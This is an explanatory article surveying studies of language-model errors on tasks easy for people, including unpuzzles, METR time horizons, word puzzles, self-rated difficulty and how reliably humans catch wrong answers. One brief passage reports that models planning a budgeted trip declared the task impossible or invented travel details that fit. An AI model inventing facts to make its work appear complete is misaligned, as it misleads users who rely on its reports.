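Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step jobs, because the errors compound. If every step carried the same independent 3% risk, the chance of finishing without an error would fall below half at 23 steps. If errors are instead concentrated in certain kinds of step, a long job without those steps may run safely, while a short job with one of them may fail a fifth of the time. Users have trouble knowing which steps are likely to fail, since all of them look easy.

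A perfect score on family pass@4 does not prove that a model has the skill but applies it inconsistently. A model that guesses among four plausible numbers of mugs has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries. Guessing would rarely produce the colours of five letters in the right order, so pass@4 is better evidence of skill for the neon sign than for the mugs.

### How people do on the same questions

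Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models averaged about 97%. People therefore failed these questions more often than the best models did, even though reviewers picked them for being easy for people.

The two figures may not mean the same thing. People miscount and misread when they hurry, and they can usually correct themselves if asked to look again. The human figure also describes single attempts, so it doesn't show how many people would get 16 answers right in a row. If a rater's mistakes were independent, their chance of doing so would be about 21%.

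The raters' scores cannot show whether the models' errors follow human difficulty. A seed passed the check only if at least three of the four raters answered it correctly, so the whole exam falls in a narrow range at the easy end of the scale. A model may complete one family every time and repeatedly fail another, but four raters are too few to distinguish how difficult the two families are for people. Testing the link would require questions from the full range of difficulty and many more people per question, as in studies that compare models with human solvers item by item.

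### Questions chosen because a model failed

The exam's error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because a question could enter only if some model had already got it wrong. This effect is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, a researcher writes 10,000 easy questions, nearly all of which models reliably get right, and keeps only those that draw at least one error in 20 answers, as the exam did. For simplicity, all five models have the same error rate on a given question.

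| Kind of question | Number written | Error rate per answer | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 0.1% | 196 |
| Treacherous | 100 | 20% | 99 |

The models get 0.3% of answers wrong over all 10,000 questions and 6.8% wrong on the 295 that remain, more than 20 times the rate. Mistaking the second figure for the overall error rate would make the models seem far less reliable than they are.

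The top models' 3% error rate on the exam is probably well above their rate on the simple questions people ask every day. The exam's own filter also raised the error rate, though nobody knows by how much, because that depends on how many candidate questions the team discarded. The reviewers' third criterion raised it too, since they kept the questions on which a failure would surprise people most.

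The filter may also have slightly favoured OpenAI's models, which took the top two places. It used five models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If successive models from one company tend to share weaknesses, the questions will be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's newer models than for OpenAI's. This cannot explain the whole spread in scores from 92.4% to 18.6%.

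According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), researchers usually begin with simple tests that reveal a glaring mistake, then run larger evaluations to see how general it is. Kelly and colleagues' exam is one of these larger evaluations. It can establish that the strongest models of late 2026 still fail on easy questions, that these failures occur in particular areas, and that some models have many more of them than others. Its makers are now adding to it through a competition, open until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

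### Famous puzzles made trivial

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) shows one way an easy question can be harder for a model than a difficult one. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 97 well-known logic puzzles from the internet and edited each as little as possible so that the answer became obvious. They called the results "unpuzzles".

One of the original problems is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

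The chameleons cannot all become the same colour. Each meeting takes one chameleon from each of two colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. To finish with a single colour, the other two must both fall to zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of three at the start. Here the differences are two, two and four.

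The unpuzzle changes only one number, from 13 to 15. The 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can then pair off, and every chameleon turns maroon.

OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes" to the second version, but a grader who looked only at the answer would have missed its faulty reasoning. It did not notice the pairing. It set up the proof for the original puzzle, found that the obstacle did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. This does not follow, because something else could still have ruled it out.

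On another pair, o1 reused the original puzzle's reasoning and got the answer wrong. The original, the "Linda problem" from psychology, describes a former student activist and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The unpuzzle states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. o1 chose the bank teller and explained the fallacy in the original, which the new question doesn't test.

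Four people marked the answers by hand and recorded whether each solution wrongly brought in material from the original puzzle, an error the researchers call "context corruption".

| Model | Original puzzles right | Unpuzzles right | Wrong unpuzzle answers with material from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 73 of 80 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 63 of 78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 37 of 50 |
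| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 32 of 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30 of 36 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not assessed |

Every model did worse on the trivial versions, by 62 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13 for o3. In the most extreme cases, which the researchers call "delirium", a model reproduced the old solution almost exactly. This happened in 40 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 answers, 22 of o1's and 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

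Selection is an even bigger problem here, because the instructions for writing an unpuzzle told the writer to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and to edit the puzzle again if they did not. The set therefore contains only edits that had fooled some model. The scores show how badly a model can do on a simple question that resembles a famous hard one, but not how often ordinary questions resemble famous hard ones.

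### Recall of a memorized original

Models fail on the unpuzzles because they are trained to predict the next word. A famous puzzle appears many times on the internet followed by the same solution, so a prompt that changes only one number still makes that solution a very likely continuation. To answer correctly, the model has to give the changed number more weight than everything else in the text. Song and colleagues describe this as a general weakness in suppressing a learned response when the context has changed, and report that some researchers trace it to the next-word objective.

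The wrong answers are the best evidence for this explanation. Between 73% and 91% of the wrong answers from the eight models assessed contained material from the original puzzle, whereas a model that was simply bad at logic would make all sorts of mistakes. One of the Gemini models answered 10 to both versions of a puzzle about 100 lockers. That is correct for the original, but in the trivial version one person opens every locker and another closes every second one, which leaves 50 open.

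In a control, a model rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in new settings with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models tested did better on the rewritten questions than on the unpuzzles. Averaged across the models, scores were 68% on the original puzzles, 52% on the unpuzzles and 62% on the rewritten versions.

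The 10-point difference exaggerates the effect of memory, even though rewriting removed only the questions' resemblance to the famous text. The researchers kept the unpuzzles because models failed them, but kept a rewritten question only if the model that wrote it could also answer it. Some of the difference would therefore have appeared even if memory played no part. The transcripts are more convincing evidence than this control.

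The effect had weakened considerably by the time of o3. On the same 64 questions, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the unpuzzles, so it did no worse on the unpuzzles when the answer was a number or a choice between options.

### Shortcuts and long chains of small steps

The same study also used tasks with no famous original, which a program generated at random. Its settings could make a task longer while keeping each step just as simple. In one task, the model had to pick which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. o1 was right every time when the formula was nested four levels deep and had 16 different statements. It scored 73% at eight levels and 35% at twelve, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

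In the transcripts, models often looked for a quick way to rule out options instead of working through the formula. This works on short formulas but fails on long ones. Similarly, when planning a trip under a budget, they tried a few routes at random and declared the task impossible, or invented travel details that fit.

Models also fail at long tasks because a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Scores would fall in the same way if the model were guessing, so they are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The evidence for shortcuts comes from reading what the models wrote.

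The researchers call these tasks easy but tedious. They are not easy when measured by the time a person needs to complete them, and a person working through a formula twelve levels deep would probably make a mistake too. The tasks support the claim that models lose accuracy over long stretches of simple work, but they are weak evidence that models fail where people reliably succeed.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

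Counting letters, like solving anagrams, is hard for language models because they process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. To count the letter r in a paragraph, a model must have learned in training how each token is spelled and must keep a running total. People see the letters on the page, so the task looks trivial to them.

The 2025 study compared counting letters with counting words, which usually correspond more closely to tokens. Given five attempts at each of 20 short paragraphs, GPT-4o could count how often a given word appeared in all 20, but could count a given letter in only 3. DeepSeek's R1 could count the word in 19 and the letter in 1. The gap fits the token explanation, but counting letters may also be harder because a given letter usually appears far more often in a paragraph than a given word.

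o1 counted both correctly every time, even in longer paragraphs. A model can therefore get round the problem, presumably by spelling the words out as it reasons. Hidden letters make a task harder for a model than it looks to a person, but they no longer make it impossible.

### Misread images

In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas reports that the two largest kinds of error were misjudged positions, directions and paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%).

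This is partly because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts (58%) include an image. But image prompts are still over-represented among the errors. Even if all the remaining errors came from text-only prompts, an image prompt would have been nearly twice as likely to produce an error as a text-only one.

These mistakes may start before the model begins to reason. A model first converts a picture into a list of numbers, and if those numbers do not clearly record which mugs are steaming, even careful reasoning starts from a wrong description. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this account, since giving models more time to reason produced much smaller gains on the visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones. The results do not prove it, because a model could also hold the right information about the picture and fail to use it.

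Whether a question involves locating or counting things in a photograph is one of the few useful clues to which easy tasks a model will get wrong. Answers to such questions are worth checking, while answers to simple questions in plain text may not need it. Users can't tell the two kinds apart by how difficult people find them, because people find both easy.

### Random errors and repeated ones

Models can also give different answers to the same question, because the program that runs them usually picks each next token partly at random. Kelly and colleagues measured this by comparing family pass@4 with family pass⁴. The top five models solved every family at least once, but not every family every time, so many of their errors were intermittent.

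Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how this changes as models grow. They wanted to know whether the failures of very capable AI would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. To find out, they split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, as when a model picks the same wrong option 30 times out of 30, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 when every error is consistent and 1 when every error is inconsistent. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions to estimate it.

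One experiment tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Error-incoherence fell with model size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

This only partly shows that larger models are dependable on easy tasks. Suppose a small model has 10 units of error on easy questions, 6 of them from variance, and a large one has 2 units, 0.5 of them from variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, drops from 60% to 25%. The large model errs much less and its answers vary much less, but it will repeat most of its remaining errors, so a user who checks a wrong answer by asking again will probably see the same mistake.

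Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions in this experiment by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them and called those with short reasoning easy, which is also not the human sense of the word. A model may reason at length about a question that a person answers at a glance, and the neon sign could well be such a case.

The two studies may appear to disagree because they chose their questions differently. Hägele and colleagues found that errors on easy questions became more systematic as models got larger, while Kelly and colleagues found that the strongest models of November 2026 still made intermittent errors on elementary tasks. Kelly and colleagues' questions include many images, and a seed could be included after a single mistake in 20 answers, which favours questions that models get wrong only occasionally. Hägele and colleagues used existing text questions that nobody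 had selected for causing model errors. Their result is better evidence about errors on ordinary easy questions, but it comes from much smaller models.

### How far more reasoning helps

Models that reason at length before answering did better on the unpuzzles than most of those that answered at once. o3 got 74% right, o1 and R1 each got 60%, and GPT-4o got 20%. But these models also differ in other ways, and even o1 gave something close to the original puzzle's solution for about a fifth of the unpuzzles. Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that the question has changed, but also room to reproduce a memorized proof.

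Hägele and colleagues raised the limit on how much a model could reason on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Anthropic's Sonnet 4. When they compared a model's attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, but about the same accuracy. An unusually long deliberation on a simple question is therefore a reason for suspicion.

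Combining several answers reduces random errors more directly. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E while the bias did not change. If a model is right 80% of the time in one of its bad families and its attempts are independent, the most common answer out of five will be right at least 94% of the time. This does not help a model that gives the memorized solution on every attempt. It also helps little when an AI agent has to act in the world, because the agent often cannot undo a step and try again.

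## Software tasks and puzzles where human difficulty predicts model success

Kelly and colleagues' exam covers only easy questions. The best evidence on how a model's errors change as tasks get harder for people comes from programming. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on tasks that take them from a second to more than a day. It has found that the time people take is a good guide to which tasks an AI will complete.

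### Timing the engineers

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning. For example, identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

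METR timed professionals who had about five years' experience on average and knew the field but had not seen the particular task. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt). The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no timings.

Working time is a good measure of difficulty for tasks that nearly every qualified person finishes, but only 286 of the 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute succeeded. A task that half the professionals failed gets the same length as one they all completed if the successful attempts took equally long, so the measure probably understates how hard the hardest tasks are.

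Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results. The logarithm of the time humans take explained roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate across tasks. This is a correlation of about −0.9, in the same direction as the high correlations Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024.

The relationship between human time and model success is strong partly because the tasks vary so much in length, since the longest takes a person about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Averaging over many models also smooths out the quirks of each one, so human time is less reliable for predicting how one model will do on one task.

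### What a time horizon implies for short tasks

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This is the item response formula, except that the researchers set a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of human time, instead of estimating it from the answers. Each doubling of the time lowers the log-odds by b. The model's time horizon is the human time at which it has a 50% chance of success.

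Suppose a model has a slope b of 0.6 and a horizon of 60 minutes. Then a is 0.6 × log₂(60), or about 3.54. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the log-odds are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. For a one-minute task, log₂(t) is zero, so the log-odds are 3.54 and the chance is 97%.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 91% |
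| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

How long a task takes a person predicts this model's success very well, and the model is more likely to complete a four-minute job than a four-hour one. But it still fails about 3% of tasks that take a person one minute. Its success rate would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 18 seconds.

The slope and horizon are invented, but the slope is realistic. It gives an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

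Stronger models have longer horizons. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 50 minutes. With the same slope of 0.6, a model with that horizon would fail about 0.7% of one-minute tasks. On this curve, the failure rate on short tasks falls as the horizon grows but never reaches zero.

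That last feature comes from the formula, not the data. The curve has only two adjustable numbers and does not fit the top and bottom of the range separately, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits. A model that improves on tasks it rarely completes can even get a shorter 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. Kwa and colleagues also had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon confidently. Their results are strong evidence that errors increase with the time a task takes humans, but weak evidence on whether a model has a safe region among the shortest tasks.

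### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 of METR's tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for the AIs from these results and used a flexible curve to describe how that difficulty rises with human time. On tasks left out of the fitting, their curves predicted success better than METR's straight line by all twelve of their measures.

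Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is a good predictor of AI difficulty over the whole suite. They count it as one where their curve is about as steep as a line with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, or steeper. At that ratio, human time explains as much of the variation in AI difficulty as it leaves unexplained. On that line, a task that is one standard deviation longer for humans (on the logarithmic scale) is 0.71 standard deviations harder for the AIs. They read the steepness off a chart instead of reducing it to one number.

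Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, also estimated the difficulty of the original 170 tasks from AI results, and found that it shared 81% of its variation with the logarithm of human time, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4. They then used the AIs' failures to predict how long people would need on other sets of programming and cybersecurity tasks, and report that the predictions agreed well with the human times available.

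Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat. In the example above, METR's formula gives the model a 93% chance on three-minute tasks and 65% on 30-minute ones. If the two are about equally hard for AIs, the true rates are about the same, and knowing how long each would take a programmer tells a user almost nothing about which one the AI will get wrong. It also means that a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

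The correction mattered most for six mid-strength AIs, mainly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) had judged this relatively unlikely to result from letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from what human completion time predicts. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same because those models complete most of the tasks in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there could be another flat stretch beyond the longest tasks now available, which take people about 30 hours.

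### Tasks of equal length

A 77% success rate on 15-minute tasks could mean that the model completes each task about three times in four, or that it always completes the same three-quarters of them and always fails the rest. Nguyen and Fithian's results favour the second. If METR's fitted probabilities were right and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

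Model success therefore depends heavily on features of the particular task that human time does not capture. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude because its formula ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. In its March note, METR instead suggested raising the 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, and called that figure very uncertain. The 80% horizon is less settled than the 50% horizon, although it matters more to cautious users.

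Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as being novel or having limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. They also read 32 of o1's failed attempts. In 16 of them the model had given up too early, which would be an unusual reason for a person of ordinary persistence to fail.

How well human time predicts AI success also depends on whose time METR measures. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AIs did worse than the maintainers' times would suggest, but about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. METR's current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore compares an AI to a new hire or a remote contractor with little background.

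This can lead experts to overestimate an AI's chance of success. Suppose a maintainer can make a fix in 10 minutes and a contractor would need 100. With the 60-minute horizon above, the maintainer would expect the AI to succeed 83% of the time, while an estimate based on the contractor's time would be 39%. The maintainer is faster because of knowledge that the AI lacks.

### Beyond software

The relation between human time and AI success is much weaker in the other kinds of work researchers have tried. METR extended its method to new areas in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Nguyen and Fithian report that the correlation was low on questions about videos, and that METR doubted whether the time horizon was a sound measure there.

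The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI work from experienced workers. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the time a task takes a human was again a poor predictor of success. Mertens and colleagues describe AI progress as a "rising tide", meaning gradual improvement across a wide range of tasks, and found little sign of "crashing waves", meaning abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. These results are consistent, because if task length hardly affects success, a better model gains a little on tasks of every length.

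Part of the weakness may come from the marking. A program decides whether code works, but workers can disagree about whether a memo is good enough, and that disagreement lowers any correlation. Even with perfect marking, a horizon measured in one field would be a poor guide to the horizon in another. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so one AI could manage day-long jobs in one field and fail at jobs of a few minutes in another. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that human time is the best yardstick for robots, as Moravec's observation about one-year-olds would suggest.

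### Words that people find and models miss

Word puzzles allow a finer comparison, because researchers can compare the share of people who solved each item with the models' results on it. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the New York Times Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make as many words as they can from seven letters, one of them compulsory. The researchers knew what share of 10,000 players had found each word in 58 puzzles.

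Seven models tried the puzzles in a total of 39 configurations, which varied in how long the model could reason. The models were somewhat more likely to fail on words that people found hard, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the model. Some words that people found very easy were too hard for nearly all the models.

| Word | Players who found it | Configurations that missed it |
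|---|---|---|
| toon | 92% | 92% |
| data | 91% | 94% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| acai | 84% | 97% |

Most words in the last column had high miss rates simply because 30 of the 39 configurations were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with at most 32 billion parameters, and even the best-scoring of those found only 23% of the valid words. But weak models don't explain all of the misses. If the other nine configurations, from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, had all found "data", its miss rate would have been at most 77%. A rate of 92% or more means that at least six of those nine missed the word in a typical puzzle. The players also had some help from the game's hints about the first letters and lengths of the remaining words.

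None of the models used a forbidden letter, so they understood the rules but failed to come up with the words. Tuck and Verma suggest that doubled or repeated letters make a model less likely to produce a word when no surrounding sentence prompts it, but they did not test this. Longer words also reduced models' success far more than people's. Players' success fell by a factor of only 1.3 between four-letter words and those of seven or more letters, while the smallest model's fell by a factor of 71.

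The models also appeared to agree more with one another than with people. The average rank correlation between models was 0.46, higher than any model's correlation with the players. The comparison is rough, because the correlation between models uses scores on whole puzzles, which are less noisy than the single-word scores used for the correlation with players. On METR's software tasks, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the successes of different models, though shared sensitivity to task length accounts for some of that. In both cases, different models are likely to struggle with many of the same items, whether or not people do.

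### Dutch puzzles that no person solved

The strongest recent models also succeed on many items that people fail. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles in which three clues point to different senses of one Dutch word. For example, the clues for *advocaat* are a football coach, a drink like eggnog and a legal profession. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles, and the researchers grouped the puzzles by how many speakers solved them.

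| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

All three models did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning at the highest setting, got 88.8% right overall, while the people averaged 54%. It also solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people got wrong. But three people are too few to show that humans can't solve a puzzle. If 30% of Dutch speakers could solve it, three of them would all get it wrong about a third of the time.

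Human difficulty would still help someone decide which of Sol's answers to check. The percentages imply about 22 errors, roughly 12 of them on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved. Checking those puzzles, about a fifth of the set, would cover just over half the errors. About three of the remaining errors would be on the 57 puzzles that everyone solved, and the others on puzzles that only some people solved.

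People and models agree partly because common words are easier for both. The correlation between success and the answer's frequency in Dutch newspapers was 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models. The models' advantage may come partly from their training text, since the clues derive from Wikipedia. A simple search program with access to 2,087 candidate answers and their Wikipedia descriptions found the right word 69% of the time.

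People and models also failed differently. The researchers first marked 79 answers wrong for the better of the two people who attempted the whole test, and 47 of those were blank. They first marked 28 of Sol's answers wrong, and seven of those were blank because it ran out of room to reason. Most of its other wrong answers fitted two of the three clues. Unlike a person's blank, a plausible wrong word doesn't immediately show that the puzzle was too hard.

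### Questions that fool both

People and language models make many of the same mistakes in everyday reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes to complete. In one, soup is on a table, somebody turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it is not on the stove, but people and models often chose "warmer".

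Small changes in content affected both. When the researchers replaced the soup with coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. Lapses of attention do not fully explain the errors, because in a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were nearly four times as likely to get it wrong when they saw it again.

Google's Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its accuracy and human accuracy across 22 combinations of scene type and question format. In the later test that changed only the object in the scene, the correlation across individual questions was 0.40, so the averages again made the model look more predictable than it was.

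Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for the cause inside the models. When they switched off components that responded to the details of a scene, such as whether it mentioned a painting or a mountain, the models' agreement with people fell sharply. Switching off components that tracked the abstract relations had much less effect. They conclude that both people and models often reason by matching patterns. Their evidence is less direct for people, whose brains they could not alter.

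The stew question also shows that human difficulty can differ from perceived difficulty. Nearly everyone in the study got it wrong, but it looks trivial, so a user would have no reason to check the model's answer. A model's mistake on such a question closely matches human difficulty but still surprises the user.

Human difficulty predicts success less well for the best models. People averaged 71% on the main set of questions, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. These two models matched people's pattern of errors less well than weaker models did because they avoided mistakes that people made. In Tuck and Verma's puzzles, by contrast, the stronger models agreed more with people. Those models still missed a third or more of the words, so many of their errors could overlap with people's.

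### Asking the model how hard a task is

Human difficulty leaves much of model success unexplained, so a model's own estimate of difficulty might be a better cue. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single checkable answer. Thirty-eight models answered every problem several times. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it, and Akimitsu sorted the ratings into four groups.

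| Model's own rating | Pairs of model and problem | Answered correctly | Never answered correctly in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 (easiest) | 565 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 617 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 604 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 (hardest) | 371 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Models could identify the problems that were hardest for them, but a rating of 2 was no better a sign of success than a rating of 6. Models failed all ten attempts at about one in seven of the problems they rated as easy.

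A user who checked only the hardest-rated group of problems would check 17% of the answers and catch about 27% of the errors. That is better than checking 17% at random, but the user would still miss most of the errors.

The ratings may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because Akimitsu pooled them across the 38 models. A weak model that rated everything easy and a strong one that rated everything hard would hide some of the relation within each model. Testing whether people's ratings do better would require human results on the same problems. A rating given in advance also differs from a model's confidence in an answer it has already worked out, which Moros-Daval's method for declining to answer uses.

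The ratings were least useful when the problem contained a distraction. Akimitsu added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each problem without changing the correct answer. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points overall, by 17.6 points on the problems the model had rated easiest, and by 6.1 points on those it had rated hardest.

Part of that difference arises because accuracy cannot fall on a problem that a model never solves, and such problems are three times as common in the hardest-rated group. When Akimitsu left them out, the pattern weakened and was only marginally significant. The models also rated the versions with the distraction 0.18 points easier than the originals on the ten-point scale, although they got those versions wrong more often. That difference was also only marginally significant, but the ratings gave no sign that the distraction had made the problems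 harder for the models.

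## People asked to check model answers

Users can't tell exactly which answers are wrong from how hard people find a problem or from the model's own rating of it. They can still read each answer and reject the bad ones. Chatbot makers count on this when they print notices like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" below the chat window.

### Marking answers right, wrong or unsure

Zhou and colleagues ran a second survey to find out how well people check model answers. Participants saw a model's answer and marked it correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They were again mostly non-experts from Prolific, who earned £9 an hour.

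The researchers were most concerned with missed errors, wrong answers that participants marked as correct. Someone who rejects a right answer loses some time, and someone who is unsure can check, but someone who misses an error may use the wrong answer in a report, spreadsheet or prescription.

There were two reasons to expect few missed errors on easy questions. Models should make few errors there if they fail where people fail, and people who can do the task themselves should catch most of the errors that remain. If a model gets a share *e* of its answers wrong, and checkers accept a share *m* of those, then *e* × *m* of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. A range of questions is a safe region if this product is close to zero, which only requires one of the two numbers to be tiny.

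In an invented example, a model gets 60% of long anagrams wrong and checkers accept 2% of the wrong answers, so they miss an error in about 1 of every 100 answers. The same model gets 10% of easy geography questions wrong and checkers accept 40% of the wrong answers, so they miss an error in 4 of every 100. Users are less likely to accept a wrong answer on the anagrams, although the model fails on them six times as often.

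The survey found a safe region in only two of the five task sets, for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the answers being generally easy to check. In science, city geography and text transformations, people missed too many errors even on the easy questions.

The paper plots the rates as curves against difficulty. Engadget reports that participants typically accepted between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers as correct. If half of a model's answers were wrong, checkers would miss between 5 and 20 errors in every 100 answers. José Hernández-Orallo concluded, "Humans are not able to supervise these models." That is too strong for tasks at the lower end of the range, where checkers accepted one wrong answer in ten, but fair for those at the upper end.

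Participants recognised hard questions as hard but still accepted many wrong answers to them. As difficulty rose, the models made more errors but participants did not reject answers more often, a pattern Zhou and colleagues call over-reliance.

People may mark a wrong answer "correct" for a fairly innocent reason. If they don't know the right answer, they can only go by their general impression of the model. When that impression is good, "correct" is a reasonable guess, but it catches no errors, because reading an answer they cannot assess does not make it more likely to be right. Where errors have serious consequences, "unsure" would be the better mark, for the same reason that an unsure model should decline to answer in such cases.

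Checkers can also miss errors on questions that look easy, if they make the same mistake as the model. Few of the people who got Studdiford and Lupyan's stew question wrong would have objected to a model that gave the same wrong answer.

### Doing a task and checking its answer

Anagrams show that an "easy" task can be one that is easy to do or one whose answer is easy to check.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
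|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | Picking out the domain of an email address | Constructing a short argument, when the model's version comes inside a long explanation |
| **Hard to do** | Unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" | Naming the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain |

Participants in Zhou and colleagues' first survey expected about 97% of people to fail the anagram of "acknowledgements". But anyone given that answer can check it by crossing off the sixteen letters one by one. Wrong answers are just as easy to spot. When o1-preview turned "myyum" into "mummy", a checker only had to notice that "mummy" has three m's and "myyum" has two.

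The Altea question is about as hard to answer, with an expected failure rate of 93%, but nothing in the answer helps a checker. Valencia is much bigger than Alicante but about 100 km from Altea, so to tell which city is right, a person would need a map, a careful measurement and a table of populations, which is enough to answer the question without the model.

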